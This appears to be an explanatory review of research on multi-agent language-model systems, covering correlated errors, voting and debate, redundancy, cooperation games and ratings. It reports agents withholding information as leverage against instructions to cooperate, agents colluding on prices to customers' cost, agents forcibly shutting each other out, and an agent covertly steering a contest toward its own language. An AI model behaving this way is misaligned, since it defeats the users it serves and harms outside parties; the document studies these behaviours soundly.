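An agent that is right 70% of the time has a variance of σ² = 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. For five such agents, the variance of the average is 0.042 when their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0) and three times as much, 0.126, when the correlation between each pair is ρ = 0.5. A group of n agents is equivalent to n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent votes, which is about 1.7 for five agents at ρ = 0.5.

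| Correlation ρ | Variance of the group's average | Expected variance among the five agents | Equivalent independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.042 | 0.21 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.126 | 0.105 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0 | 1 |

As the correlation rises, the agents disagree less, but their average becomes less predictable. Judged by internal agreement, the most correlated group would seem the most reliable, even though its average varies as much as a single agent's answer.

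Adding agents does not average out errors that are correlated across agents. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) notes that the variance of the group's average cannot fall below ρσ², where ρ is the correlation between agents' errors and σ² is the variance of a single agent's error. *Odds Law* (2026) expresses the same limit in votes: a group is never equivalent to more than 1/ρ independent voters. At a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand agents are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

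The correlation alone doesn't determine how often the majority is right. If five agents give one shared answer to half of the questions and answer the other half independently, their correlation is 0.5 and the majority is right 77% of the time. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) uses a different statistical model, in which the agents' chance of success varies smoothly from question to question. With five agents and the same correlation, the majority in that model is right 72% of the time. In the paper's own data, from language models producing trading signals, the correlation was 0.96, which makes three signals equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected from independent signals.

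### Shared models and shared context

Agents that run the same model with the same prompt tend to fail on the same questions. Even if their answers to each question are independent draws, their errors correlate across a test because the chance of success differs between questions. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows that, as the number of samples grows, the vote is right on exactly those questions where the model's most common answer is right. That answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong answers are scattered. On the remaining questions, adding agents makes the vote settle more consistently on a wrong answer.

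Voting across runs can correct few errors if a model's answers hardly vary. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), models cast votes on behalf of people. Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of those people, and using five runs instead of one produced no statistically detectable gain in accuracy.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured how strongly models' errors correlate. They collected 174,384 yes-or-no verdicts from 28 models on factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and common misconceptions. When they sampled one model repeatedly at a temperature of 0.7, the median correlation between its errors was 1.00, and a majority vote of three samples was barely better than a single sample. For models from different families with downloadable weights, the correlation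 averaged about 0.6.

These are latent correlations. They treat each verdict as a hidden score above or below a cut-off and estimate how closely the scores move together, so they are usually higher than the correlation between the errors themselves. In Li and Hai's simplest model, the error rate of an infinitely large majority is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where p is one agent's accuracy and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If p is 0.8 and ρ is 0.6, the majority is wrong 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one agent. Mixing models helps, but about two thirds of the error remains.

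*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar limit with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, calculated as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39). The majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 questions, and the best single model on 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

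Some of these shared errors may be defensible answers. Kohli counted the most common label among 100 people as correct, but people often disagreed about the same sentences, so the 22-point gap may overstate what a more varied panel could gain. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, but a developer without the correct answers wouldn't know which model to pick.

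Giving copies of the same model different context can make their errors overlap slightly less. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three versions of a classifier for speakers at city council meetings. All three used the same model but showed it different examples or different parts of the meeting. Individually, they were right 84.7% to 86.7% of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time.

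Similar agents can also cause problems outside of voting. Anthropic reports that 18 of 30 agents starting work on a shared game gave their branch (a separate line of work in the code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where the agents could talk, they all chose the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

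The most wasteful example was a job queue with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Frequent requests can help one agent if the others request places less often, but they fail when every agent makes them. A majority vote wouldn't have helped, since most of the agents had chosen this strategy. They needed to act differently from one another, for example by taking turns.

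Anthropic's explanation is that agents differ only in their context, surrounding software and underlying model. The examples fit this explanation, but the experiments had no matched human groups, so they don't show how much more alike agents are than people. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude.

### Agents that copy one another

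Agents that would otherwise err independently can make correlated errors when they read each other's answers. Suppose five agents each have a 70% chance of answering a question correctly by themselves, but four of them copy the first one to answer. The group is then unanimous on every run but right on only 70% of runs. A majority vote among five independent agents would be right on 84%.

When agents copy each other, the team's answer to a question depends on who spoke first and what that agent happened to say, so the team can agree completely within each run and still reach opposite results on different runs. A shared blind spot instead makes the team fail on the same questions every time. Copying may also have contributed to the drift between reruns of the policy committees.

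*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) compares debate to Pólya's urn. The urn starts with two white balls and one black ball, and each ball drawn at random is returned with another of the same colour. Before the first draw, every draw has a two-thirds chance of being white. But early draws change the odds for later ones, so each urn settles on its own mixture, and a quarter of urns end up mostly black.

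In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) proved a similar result for a simplified debate. Each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer, picks an answer at random in proportion to the tallies, and then adds the answers it has read to its tallies. The agents' expected belief in the right answer stays the same from round to round, so debate can make them more alike without making them more accurate on average.

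The proof assumes that agents give right and wrong answers equal weight. If agents can recognise a sound argument, a correct answer can spread faster than a wrong one. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares this result with a competing theory in which debate beats voting once some agent has produced a response that strongly supports the truth. Agents can also lead each other to a wrong answer, as in the hidden-profile tasks where groups agreed too early.

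### Where long conversations end up

Agents may also drift towards the same ideas over a long conversation. In the main experiment of *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, three agents with no set task talked for 1,000 rounds. The researchers converted each ten-round block of text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured its distance from the first block. The agents' vocabulary kept growing, but the average distance over the last 500 rounds was only 0.19 on a scale where embeddings pointing in unrelated directions score 1. Reddit discussions matched for topic and length moved 0.14 further from their starting point. Separate runs of the experiment stayed fairly close in meaning.

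The pattern appeared across ten models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. None of the 13 remedies, which included adding agents and mixing models, reliably widened the range of ideas. Raising Phi-4's temperature from 0 to 2 changed its wording without producing new ideas. It used about 36 times as many distinct words, but the distance from the starting point fell from 0.15 to 0.02.

A single model continuing its own text levelled off in a similar way, so the effect doesn't require contact between agents. The measure also tracks subject matter rather than decisions. Two committees can weigh the same considerations and recommend different options, so these results don't conflict with the divergence between committee reruns.

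In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) studied 20-turn debates between pairs of agents on 20 controversial topics. When both agents ran on the same model, their debates tended to end in a region of meaning and style characteristic of that model, which Ko and Geiping call an attractor. When they repeated some debates with three random seeds, the debates ended in similar regions.

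Their numerical score is weaker evidence that the regions are separate. It divides the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the spread of one model's own endpoints. They treat any value above 1 as separation, but the score can't fall below 1, and it would equal 2 for two models with the same centre and spread. Four of the eight models scored below 2.

When different models debated, each tended to become more like its partner, but some changed more than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed little and drew other models towards its habits, such as commenting on the debate itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. A developer who mixes models to get varied, independent opinions may therefore lose some of that variety once the agents start talking.

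Agents can converge on a higher level of confidence than any of them had at first. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, asked three agents to diagnose a disease from its symptoms and then revise their probabilities over five rounds. Each agent read one neighbour's answer per round. If the agents only averaged their views, no probability could rise above its highest starting value. In one run with Llama-3.1-70B, the probability of the correct diagnosis, COVID, rose from 0.60 to 0.93, higher than any agent's starting value.

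Pokharel and Dantu explain this with a hidden belief, or anchor, that keeps pulling on each agent. If agent i currently gives a diagnosis probability x_i and its neighbour gives it x_j, the change in the next round is

−α(x_i − x_j) − β_i(x_i − b_i),

where b_i is the anchor, α is the strength of the neighbour's pull and β_i is the strength of the anchor's. If copies of one model have similar anchors, discussion could lead them all to the same error even when their first answers differed.

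The evidence for anchors comes mainly from Llama. On runs not used to fit it, the formula explained 44% of the variation in Llama's changes, compared with about 5% for simpler averaging rules. It did no better than those rules for Qwen3-32B and much worse for gpt-oss-20b. The anchor is also inferred from the agents' answers, not measured inside the model. Confidence might instead rise because each agent treats a copy's agreement as independent confirmation. Llama's views moved the most, but its groups favoured the correct diagnosis less often, in 43% of runs compared with 57% for each of the other models.

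### Picking an answer or debating it

If discussion makes agents more alike, collecting separate answers and choosing among them may work better. *DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) reports a large advantage for this approach. Five small models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, drafted answers to 270 questions. In the baseline, GPT-4o read the five drafts and picked the best. The alternatives were a blind ranking, a scoring system, and a debate in which each agent defended one draft before GPT-4o chose the winner. GPT-4o then judged the final answers. The baseline won 82.5% of the time, the debate 13.8%, the ranking 3.2% and the scoring system 0.6%.

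The comparison favours the baseline because GPT-4o both selected the baseline's answer and judged the contest, so its verdict partly repeated its earlier choice. The ranking and scoring procedures used a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, to choose their answers. The win rates also measure GPT-4o's preference rather than accuracy, although every question had a reference answer.

The percentages are also hard to interpret. Kaushal and Singh describe separate contests between the baseline and each procedure, but the four win rates add up to about 100%, as they would if all four competed at once. So the 82.5% and 13.8% aren't the results of a two-way match.

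A second judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed with 78.1% of the baseline's wins. Counting only those wins, the baseline is still ahead on about 64% of the questions, so GPT-4o's bias toward its own choices probably doesn't fully explain the lead. The baseline also used five models, and none of the procedures let agents revise their drafts. The experiment therefore compares ways of choosing among five answers, and doesn't test whether one agent is better than several or whether discussion improves an answer.

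Choi and colleagues ran a fairer test. They gave the same questions to five copies of a model and compared a majority vote on the initial answers with the group's answers after debate. They scored accuracy on seven benchmarks, mostly against known answers. The table shows the averages, using the best of nine debate set-ups for each model.

| Model | One agent | Majority vote | Best debate |
|---|---|---|---|
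| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

Voting scored about 3 points higher than debate for each model, a much smaller gap than in *DeliberationBench*. The gap also varied by subject. On arithmetic, Qwen agents scored 99% by voting, but 76% after two rounds of open debate and 67% after three. The last score is below the single-agent average of 81%, so the agents must have been losing correct answers, not just copying each other at random. On common-sense questions, Qwen's debates did slightly better than its vote. These are small models from 2024, and stronger ones may be better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

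### Redundancy as a remedy

Some developers go further and treat agents as unreliable components, duplicating them until the whole system is dependable. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) split a job into small steps, give each step to five agents and bring in up to 13 when the vote is contested. They report that this reduces errors from 5% of steps to 3.4 per million, the target of the Six Sigma manufacturing standard.

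Their calculation assumes that each agent is right more than half the time, that errors are independent, and that agents that err don't tend to give the same wrong answer. The 3.4 figure is a projection from these assumptions. Patel and colleagues state in an appendix that their error rates follow from the binomial formula, the same arithmetic as for the five voters above. They don't report how many steps, if any, they tested to support the figure, and confirming a rate that low would take nearly 900,000 steps without an error.

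The projection has problems even if errors are independent. For 13 agents, the formula gives about 1 error per million, not 3.4. The system also doesn't always use 13 agents. Its stated rule accepts an answer once 60% of the votes agree, so on a yes-or-no question it would always stop at five agents, where the formula gives 1,160 errors per million. If the system instead added agents after a 3–2 split, as some of the paper's examples suggest, it would still accept a wrong answer backed by four or five of the first five agents about 30 times per million.

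Correlation matters far more. Patel and colleagues report an error correlation of 0.08 between different model families, much lower than Kohli's 0.39. Their own formula for correlated errors gives an upper limit of

(1 − ρ) × (error rate if independent) + ρ × (one agent's error rate).

With ρ = 0.08 and 13 agents, the formula gives an error rate of about 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million. That would still be a large improvement on 5%, though it is about a thousand times the headline rate of 3.4 errors per million. The paper concludes that the system could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, but solving the formula for the headline rate gives a maximum of about 0.00005.

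Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't correct a bias that all the agents share. If the bug-fixing team had five verifiers who all misread "orders of €50 or more" in the same way, they would approve the same faulty fix. The team would learn more from running the program on an order of exactly €50 than from five more votes.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports a full-scale test in which redundancy worked. The test used GPT-4.1-mini to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs. The 20-disk version takes 1,048,575 moves, so an agent that made one mistake per 1,000 moves would have practically no chance of finishing.

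They gave each move to a fresh set of agents, which saw only the current position, the previous move and a general strategy. For every move, they collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. If each agent is right with probability p and there is only one plausible wrong answer, the wrong answer wins with probability

(1 − p)³/(p³ + (1 − p)³).

At p = 0.999 this is about one in a billion, so the chance of any error in the whole puzzle is roughly 0.1%. The system made every move correctly.

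Meyerson and colleagues also checked whether separate runs went wrong on the same moves. Before the full attempt, they ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves, and no move went wrong both times. But in the full attempt, when they counted long or badly formatted answers as votes, more moves started with two wrong answers than independent errors would produce. Discarding those answers reduced this overlap, but one move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

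The puzzle suits voting unusually well. Every move has one right answer that software can compare exactly, and the prompt supplied the strategy, so the agents only had to carry it out. Voting removed their occasional slips, but it wouldn't have corrected a wrong strategy they all followed.

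## How motives and other players change results

The agents that solved the Towers of Hanoi shared one goal and did not need each other's help. Agents in a team often do need that help, and agents in a market or a game may have their own goals. In these settings, the same model can do well with one set of partners or opponents and badly with another, so its score depends on the other players as well as on the model.

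### Helping when it costs nothing

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested whether agents help each other when they lose nothing by helping. Ten agents running on the same model worked for 20 rounds. Each held some of 100 pieces of information and always had two tasks to finish, each requiring four pieces. A public directory listed who held what. Agents could request pieces, send them and submit tasks as often as they liked, and they kept a copy of any piece they sent.

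Every agent had instructions to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue, but each earned revenue only from the tasks it submitted. An agent therefore gained and lost nothing by sending a piece to another agent.

The best policy is to request every missing piece, send whatever others request and submit each task as soon as it is complete. A pair of tasks then takes about two rounds, so ten agents should finish around 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A program that followed this policy averaged 204 tasks.

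To test whether agents failed because they were unable to do the tasks or because they withheld pieces, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, software requested every missing piece and the agents chose whether to send it. In the other, software answered every request truthfully, so the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks. The table shows tasks completed as a share of perfect play, averaged over five runs in the ordinary version.

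| Model | Ordinary version | Software makes the requests | Software answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3 both did badly in the ordinary version, but for opposite reasons. Gemini's agents sent information when asked but were poor at requesting it and submitting their tasks. The o3 agents requested information and submitted tasks almost perfectly once software supplied the requested information, so their main problem was sending it. In 39% of their private notes, o3 agents wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and one called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip".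 Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 agents never wrote such notes.

Yadav and colleagues also describe o3-mini's failures as withholding, but the evidence for this is weaker. Its agents answered 95% of requests in the ordinary version and mentioned withholding or leverage in only 0.1% of their notes. Their output fell by two thirds when software made the requests, which shouldn't happen if withholding was their only fault. The large number of automatic requests may have confused them.

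General ability, measured by a model's rating on Chatbot Arena (a site where people vote for the better of two answers), explained only 2.5% of the variation in these scores (R² = 0.025). But with only eight models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong relationship in either direction is still possible. Stronger models were clearly not always better teammates, since agents running o3 finished 34 tasks and agents running the weaker o3-mini finished 103.

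Small changes to the rules or instructions raised output considerably. o3's output rose from 34 tasks to 100 when the researchers gave senders a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece they sent, and from 34 to 63 when the instructions spelled out the best policy in three steps. GPT-5-mini improved more with the three steps (from 79 to 157) than with the bonus (to 137), even though withholding seemed to be its problem too. Its agents may not have seen that sharing freely was the best way to reach the group's goal.

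### Contributing to a shared pool

In a public-goods game, helping does have a cost. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave each of seven agents 20 tokens per round for 15 rounds. Each agent chose how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally. An agent that contributed c tokens therefore received

(20 − c) + 1.6 × (total contributions)/N,

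where N is the number of agents sharing the pool. With all seven in one group, each token contributed is worth 1.6 tokens to the group but returns only 0.23 to the contributor. A selfish agent therefore contributes nothing and lives off the others, which economists call free-riding.

Each round, the agents also chose between two groups with separate pools. In one group, members could sanction each other by spending a token to add one token to another member's payoff or remove three. Punishment can deter free-riders, but each use destroys four tokens, and every agent would prefer that someone else spend the token. Including the tokens set aside for sanctions, each agent earns 52 tokens per round if everyone contributes everything and 40 if nobody contributes.

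The experiments ran from January to March 2025. The first four models in the table are conventional, and the rest are reasoning models. Free-riding here means contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Average payoff | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 46.8 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 41.4 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 | 0% |
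| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 37.0 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 41.5 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43.7 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 43.5 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 | 69% |

Every conventional model contributed more than every reasoning model, but o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned more. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini with high reasoning each come from a single run, while the others are averages of five runs. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so the gap could be due to how OpenAI trained them.

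Higher contributions didn't always raise a group's payoff. Without punishment, the average payoff is 40 tokens plus 0.6 times the average contribution, so o3-mini agents with high reasoning would have earned about 47.5 tokens. They earned 37.0, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. Human players in an earlier version of the game punished more often than they rewarded, but every model did the opposite.

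Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave the agents in this game no goal, so an agent that free-rides isn't disobeying instructions. The o3 agents that withheld free information, however, had been explicitly told to help the group. The two experiments therefore measure different things. A developer who wants cooperation should first check whether the prompt includes an instruction to cooperate.

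### Do newer reasoning models cooperate less?

Later experiments don't support a general rule that reasoning makes agents selfish. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. In games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Which company made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time in its ordinary form and 26.5% in its reasoning form, a far smaller gap than those between companies.

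Cooperation also changed between model generations. It fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. Replacing an agent's model with its successor can therefore change how the agent treats its partners, even if the successor is more capable in other respects.

An average cooperation rate can also hide the round in which an agent stops cooperating. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round nine but never in round ten, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round.

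Reasoning may make agents respond more strongly to their partner's behaviour, rather than making them less cooperative. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (October 2026), the partner's strategy influenced three reasoning models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) more than it influenced non-reasoning models. When cooperation was the best choice for both the player and the pair, the reasoning models always cooperated and the non-reasoning models did not. That test used only one run per model in each condition.

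None of these experiments repeats the 2025 public-goods test exactly. The closest is *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026), which used groups of four agents on open-weight models, with the same multiplier and with punishment in some games. In the first round, eight of the eleven models contributed about as much as human players, but no model matched human contributions by the end. Only one of the models had special training for reasoning, and it completed only part of the tests, so the study can't settle the question.

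### Telling agents that their partner is similar

An agent may cooperate if it believes its partner thinks like it does. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (August 2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues had nine models play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma and told them how similar they were to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%. They sampled each decision ten times. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly every time.

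Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation at similarity scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 7 of 10 samples at 80% similarity but in none at 100%. GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every score.

Most of these agents justified cooperation as the best choice for themselves. Suppose an agent believes its partner will match its choice with probability b and otherwise defect. With the payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection), cooperating earns 3b on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better if b is above one third.

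The threshold depends on what the agent assumes about the remaining cases. If the partner instead does the opposite whenever it doesn't match the agent's choice, a defector earns 1 with probability b and 5 with probability 1 − b. Cooperation is then better only if b exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. The models made both assumptions, though the first was much more common.

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that best indicates a good outcome, so an agent should cooperate if its cooperation is good evidence that its partner will too. Causal decision theory recommends defection, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason causally, even at 100% similarity.

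The bigger practical problem is that the models accepted poor evidence of similarity. Kundu and colleagues told five of the models which test had supposedly produced the similarity score. The source made little difference, even when the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored these random scores, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the random score was 100%.

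The researchers also calculated real scores from the models' answers to existing benchmarks and had the models play each other. Scores based on moral dilemmas or personality questions led to mostly cooperative play. Scores based on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, led to almost constant defection because the models gave different answers. The same pair of agents could therefore cooperate or defect depending on which questions the scores were based on.

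### Sellers that match each other's prices

Cooperation between agents can harm people outside the group. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a pricing game as sellers that paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. In the basic economic model, customers buy from the cheapest seller. Suppose the wholesale price is 10 and four sellers split 100 customers equally at a price of 15, so each makes a profit of 125. A seller that drops its price to 14.99 takes every customer and earns 499, until the others respond. This undercutting should push the price down towards 10.

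When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. After Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched prices to the penny by reading a public board that listed everyone's offers.

Identical prices don't by themselves prove collusion, because sellers with the same costs also charge the same price under full competition. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had reported how far prices stayed above 10 without the private channel, and in how many runs. Still, the experiment shows that removing a channel doesn't stop agents from coordinating if they can observe each other's actions.

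These agents kept to a shared strategy that benefited all of them, but identical agents in Anthropic's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma all defected at once. Similarity between agents therefore doesn't determine whether they cooperate.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Agents can also conflict because their users want different things. Anthropic asked three agents running on the same Claude model to rewrite one shared program, each in a different programming language. The agents didn't know about each other at first. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

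The agents usually took the others' changes for deliberate obstruction and began to obstruct them in return. Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

- **Force:** one agent shut the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent gave up.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed to a resolution.
- **Unsettled:** the conflict was still going on when time ran out.

| Model | How the episodes ended |
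|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Most by force or unsettled, with dozens unsettled |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 98% in a truce |

Mythos 5's result is clear, at 98% of 120 episodes with a 95% interval of about 94% to 99.5%. But the final outcome doesn't always show what happened earlier in an episode. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force before reversing its actions, and the agents agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't always better at avoiding conflict and can take forceful action more quickly.

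A truce also doesn't mean the users got what they wanted. The shared program could end up in only one language, so at least two of the three agents had to fail at their original task, however well they behaved. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a contest over which language gave the fastest program, and the losers gave way. In one of these, the agent assigned Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. An evaluation that counted only completed instructions would score a settlement by contest the same as a victory by force.

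All three agents in each episode ran on the same model, so the results don't show what would happen if one Mythos 5 agent were placed with two Opus 4.6 agents. Mythos 5's truces required all three agents to agree, and less cooperative partners might have refused.

### How a single rating can mislead

In competitive games, a model's average score also depends on whom it has played, so it may not predict results against unfamiliar opponents. Suppose player A beats B in 70% of their matches, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%. If each pair plays equally often, every player wins half its matches. All three get the same rating, which predicts an even contest in every match, even though one player in each pair wins 70% of the time.

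The most common rating system is Elo, which chess players use. It gives each player a number, R, and predicts that player i's expected score against player j is

1/(1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400)).

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two numbers. *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025) notes that this forces all players into a single order, so no choice of numbers can represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

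Adding players can also change the ranking, even if no one plays differently. Suppose two copies of B join the tournament, and copies of B split their matches evenly with each other.

| Player | Average win rate with A, B and C | Average win rate with two more copies of B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% |
| B (each copy) | 50% | 50% |
| C | 50% | 40% |

A now appears to be the best player and C the worst, but C still beats A in 70% of their matches. A developer could create the same distortion by entering several versions of one model. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) demonstrates a rating method that avoids this distortion. The method weights opponents by how often they would appear in an equilibrium of the game between the players. In rock-paper-scissors, it rates every move zero, even if someone adds a second copy of rock.

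Circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, can also be due to luck. If three equally good players each play one another once and every match has a winner, the results form a circle one time in four. *Who is a Better Player* (2025) reports circles among language models playing five board games and interprets them as a sign that each model has different strengths. The study used three rounds of matches between all pairs, so chance could explain some of its circles.

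### Poker and Werewolf by opponent and role

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran tournaments large enough to reduce this problem. In poker, ten models each played 20,000 hands against every other model, for 900,000 hands in all. To reduce the effect of lucky cards, each set of hands was dealt twice, with players swapping seats and cards the second time. Winnings are measured in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.

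| Model | Average winnings per 100 hands (95% interval) | Results against the nine opponents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 47 (40 to 54) | Won most matches against all nine |
| o3 | 30 (22 to 38) | Behind only against GPT-5.2 |
| Grok 4 | 27 (15 to 39) | Won most matches against only three |
| GPT-5 mini | −95 (−103 to −87) | Won most matches against two |

Grok 4 had the third-highest winnings, although it beat only three opponents in most of their matches. It earned large amounts from a few weak players, including GPT-5 mini, which it beat 90% of the time. A developer who chose by average winnings would pick Grok 4 over Claude Opus 4.5, which averaged 18, but that could be a mistake if the agent will face stronger opponents.

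GPT-5 mini lost about 95 big blinds per 100 hands to a typical opponent, which affected every other model's average winnings. A model that won that amount from GPT-5 mini and averaged 13 per 100 hands across all nine opponents would average (9 × 13 − 95)/8, or about 3, against the other eight. However, GPT-5 mini won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro, so it was not the weaker player in every pairing.

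The models' ranking also changed with the game. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rating in chess and in Werewolf but came eighth of ten in poker, while GPT-5.2 won the poker tournament and came fourth in chess. The number of illegal moves a model attempted in chess varied considerably with its opponent and was closely related to the opponent's strength.

Werewolf is a game of bluffing and deduction in which two secret werewolves try to eliminate six villagers before the villagers identify them. One villager, the seer, can learn another player's role each night, and another, the doctor, can protect someone from attack. A model's chance of winning therefore depends partly on which role it draws. With Gemini 3 Pro playing all eight seats, the villagers won 73% of 500 games under the standard rules and 57% under rules designed to make the game fairer.

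Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues calculated each model's rating in each role from 31,472 games of Werewolf between eight models. The two Gemini 3 models did well in every role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast lowered their team's chances of winning when they played the seer, who has to persuade the villagers without becoming the werewolves' next target. GPT-5 mini did badly in every role.

GPT-5 mini looked much more capable in a different version of the game. When it was on the villagers' side in *SocialGym* (2026), it chose a werewolf in 77% of 151 elimination votes, compared with 39% for random voting. This doesn't contradict its low rating in *Game Arena*, because the two tournaments had different rules and players, and identifying a werewolf is only part of winning.

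The complete Werewolf results contained no circles. When the researchers repeatedly drew samples from the data, samples of 1,000 games contained about two circles on average, while samples as large as the original dataset contained about 0.05. Most of the circles in small samples were therefore due to chance. This result combines all the roles, so it doesn't rule out circles within one role.

A single rating can still be useful when the players don't form a strict order. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) found that Elo often predicts results well even when its assumptions are false, though more complex methods do better once each player has played many games. A single rating is least useful for predicting how an agent will do against one particular opponent.

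### Negotiation by seat

A negotiator's role can also affect its results and the size of the gaps between models. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) reports a game in which one agent sells an item to another. These are the results for four older models as sellers, with approximate 95% intervals calculated from the number of games.

| Seller | Games | Win rate | Approximate interval |
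|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 289 | 68% | 63% to 73% |
| GPT-4o | 291 | 64% | 58% to 69% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 281 | 60% | 54% to 65% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 292 | 8% | 5% to 11% |

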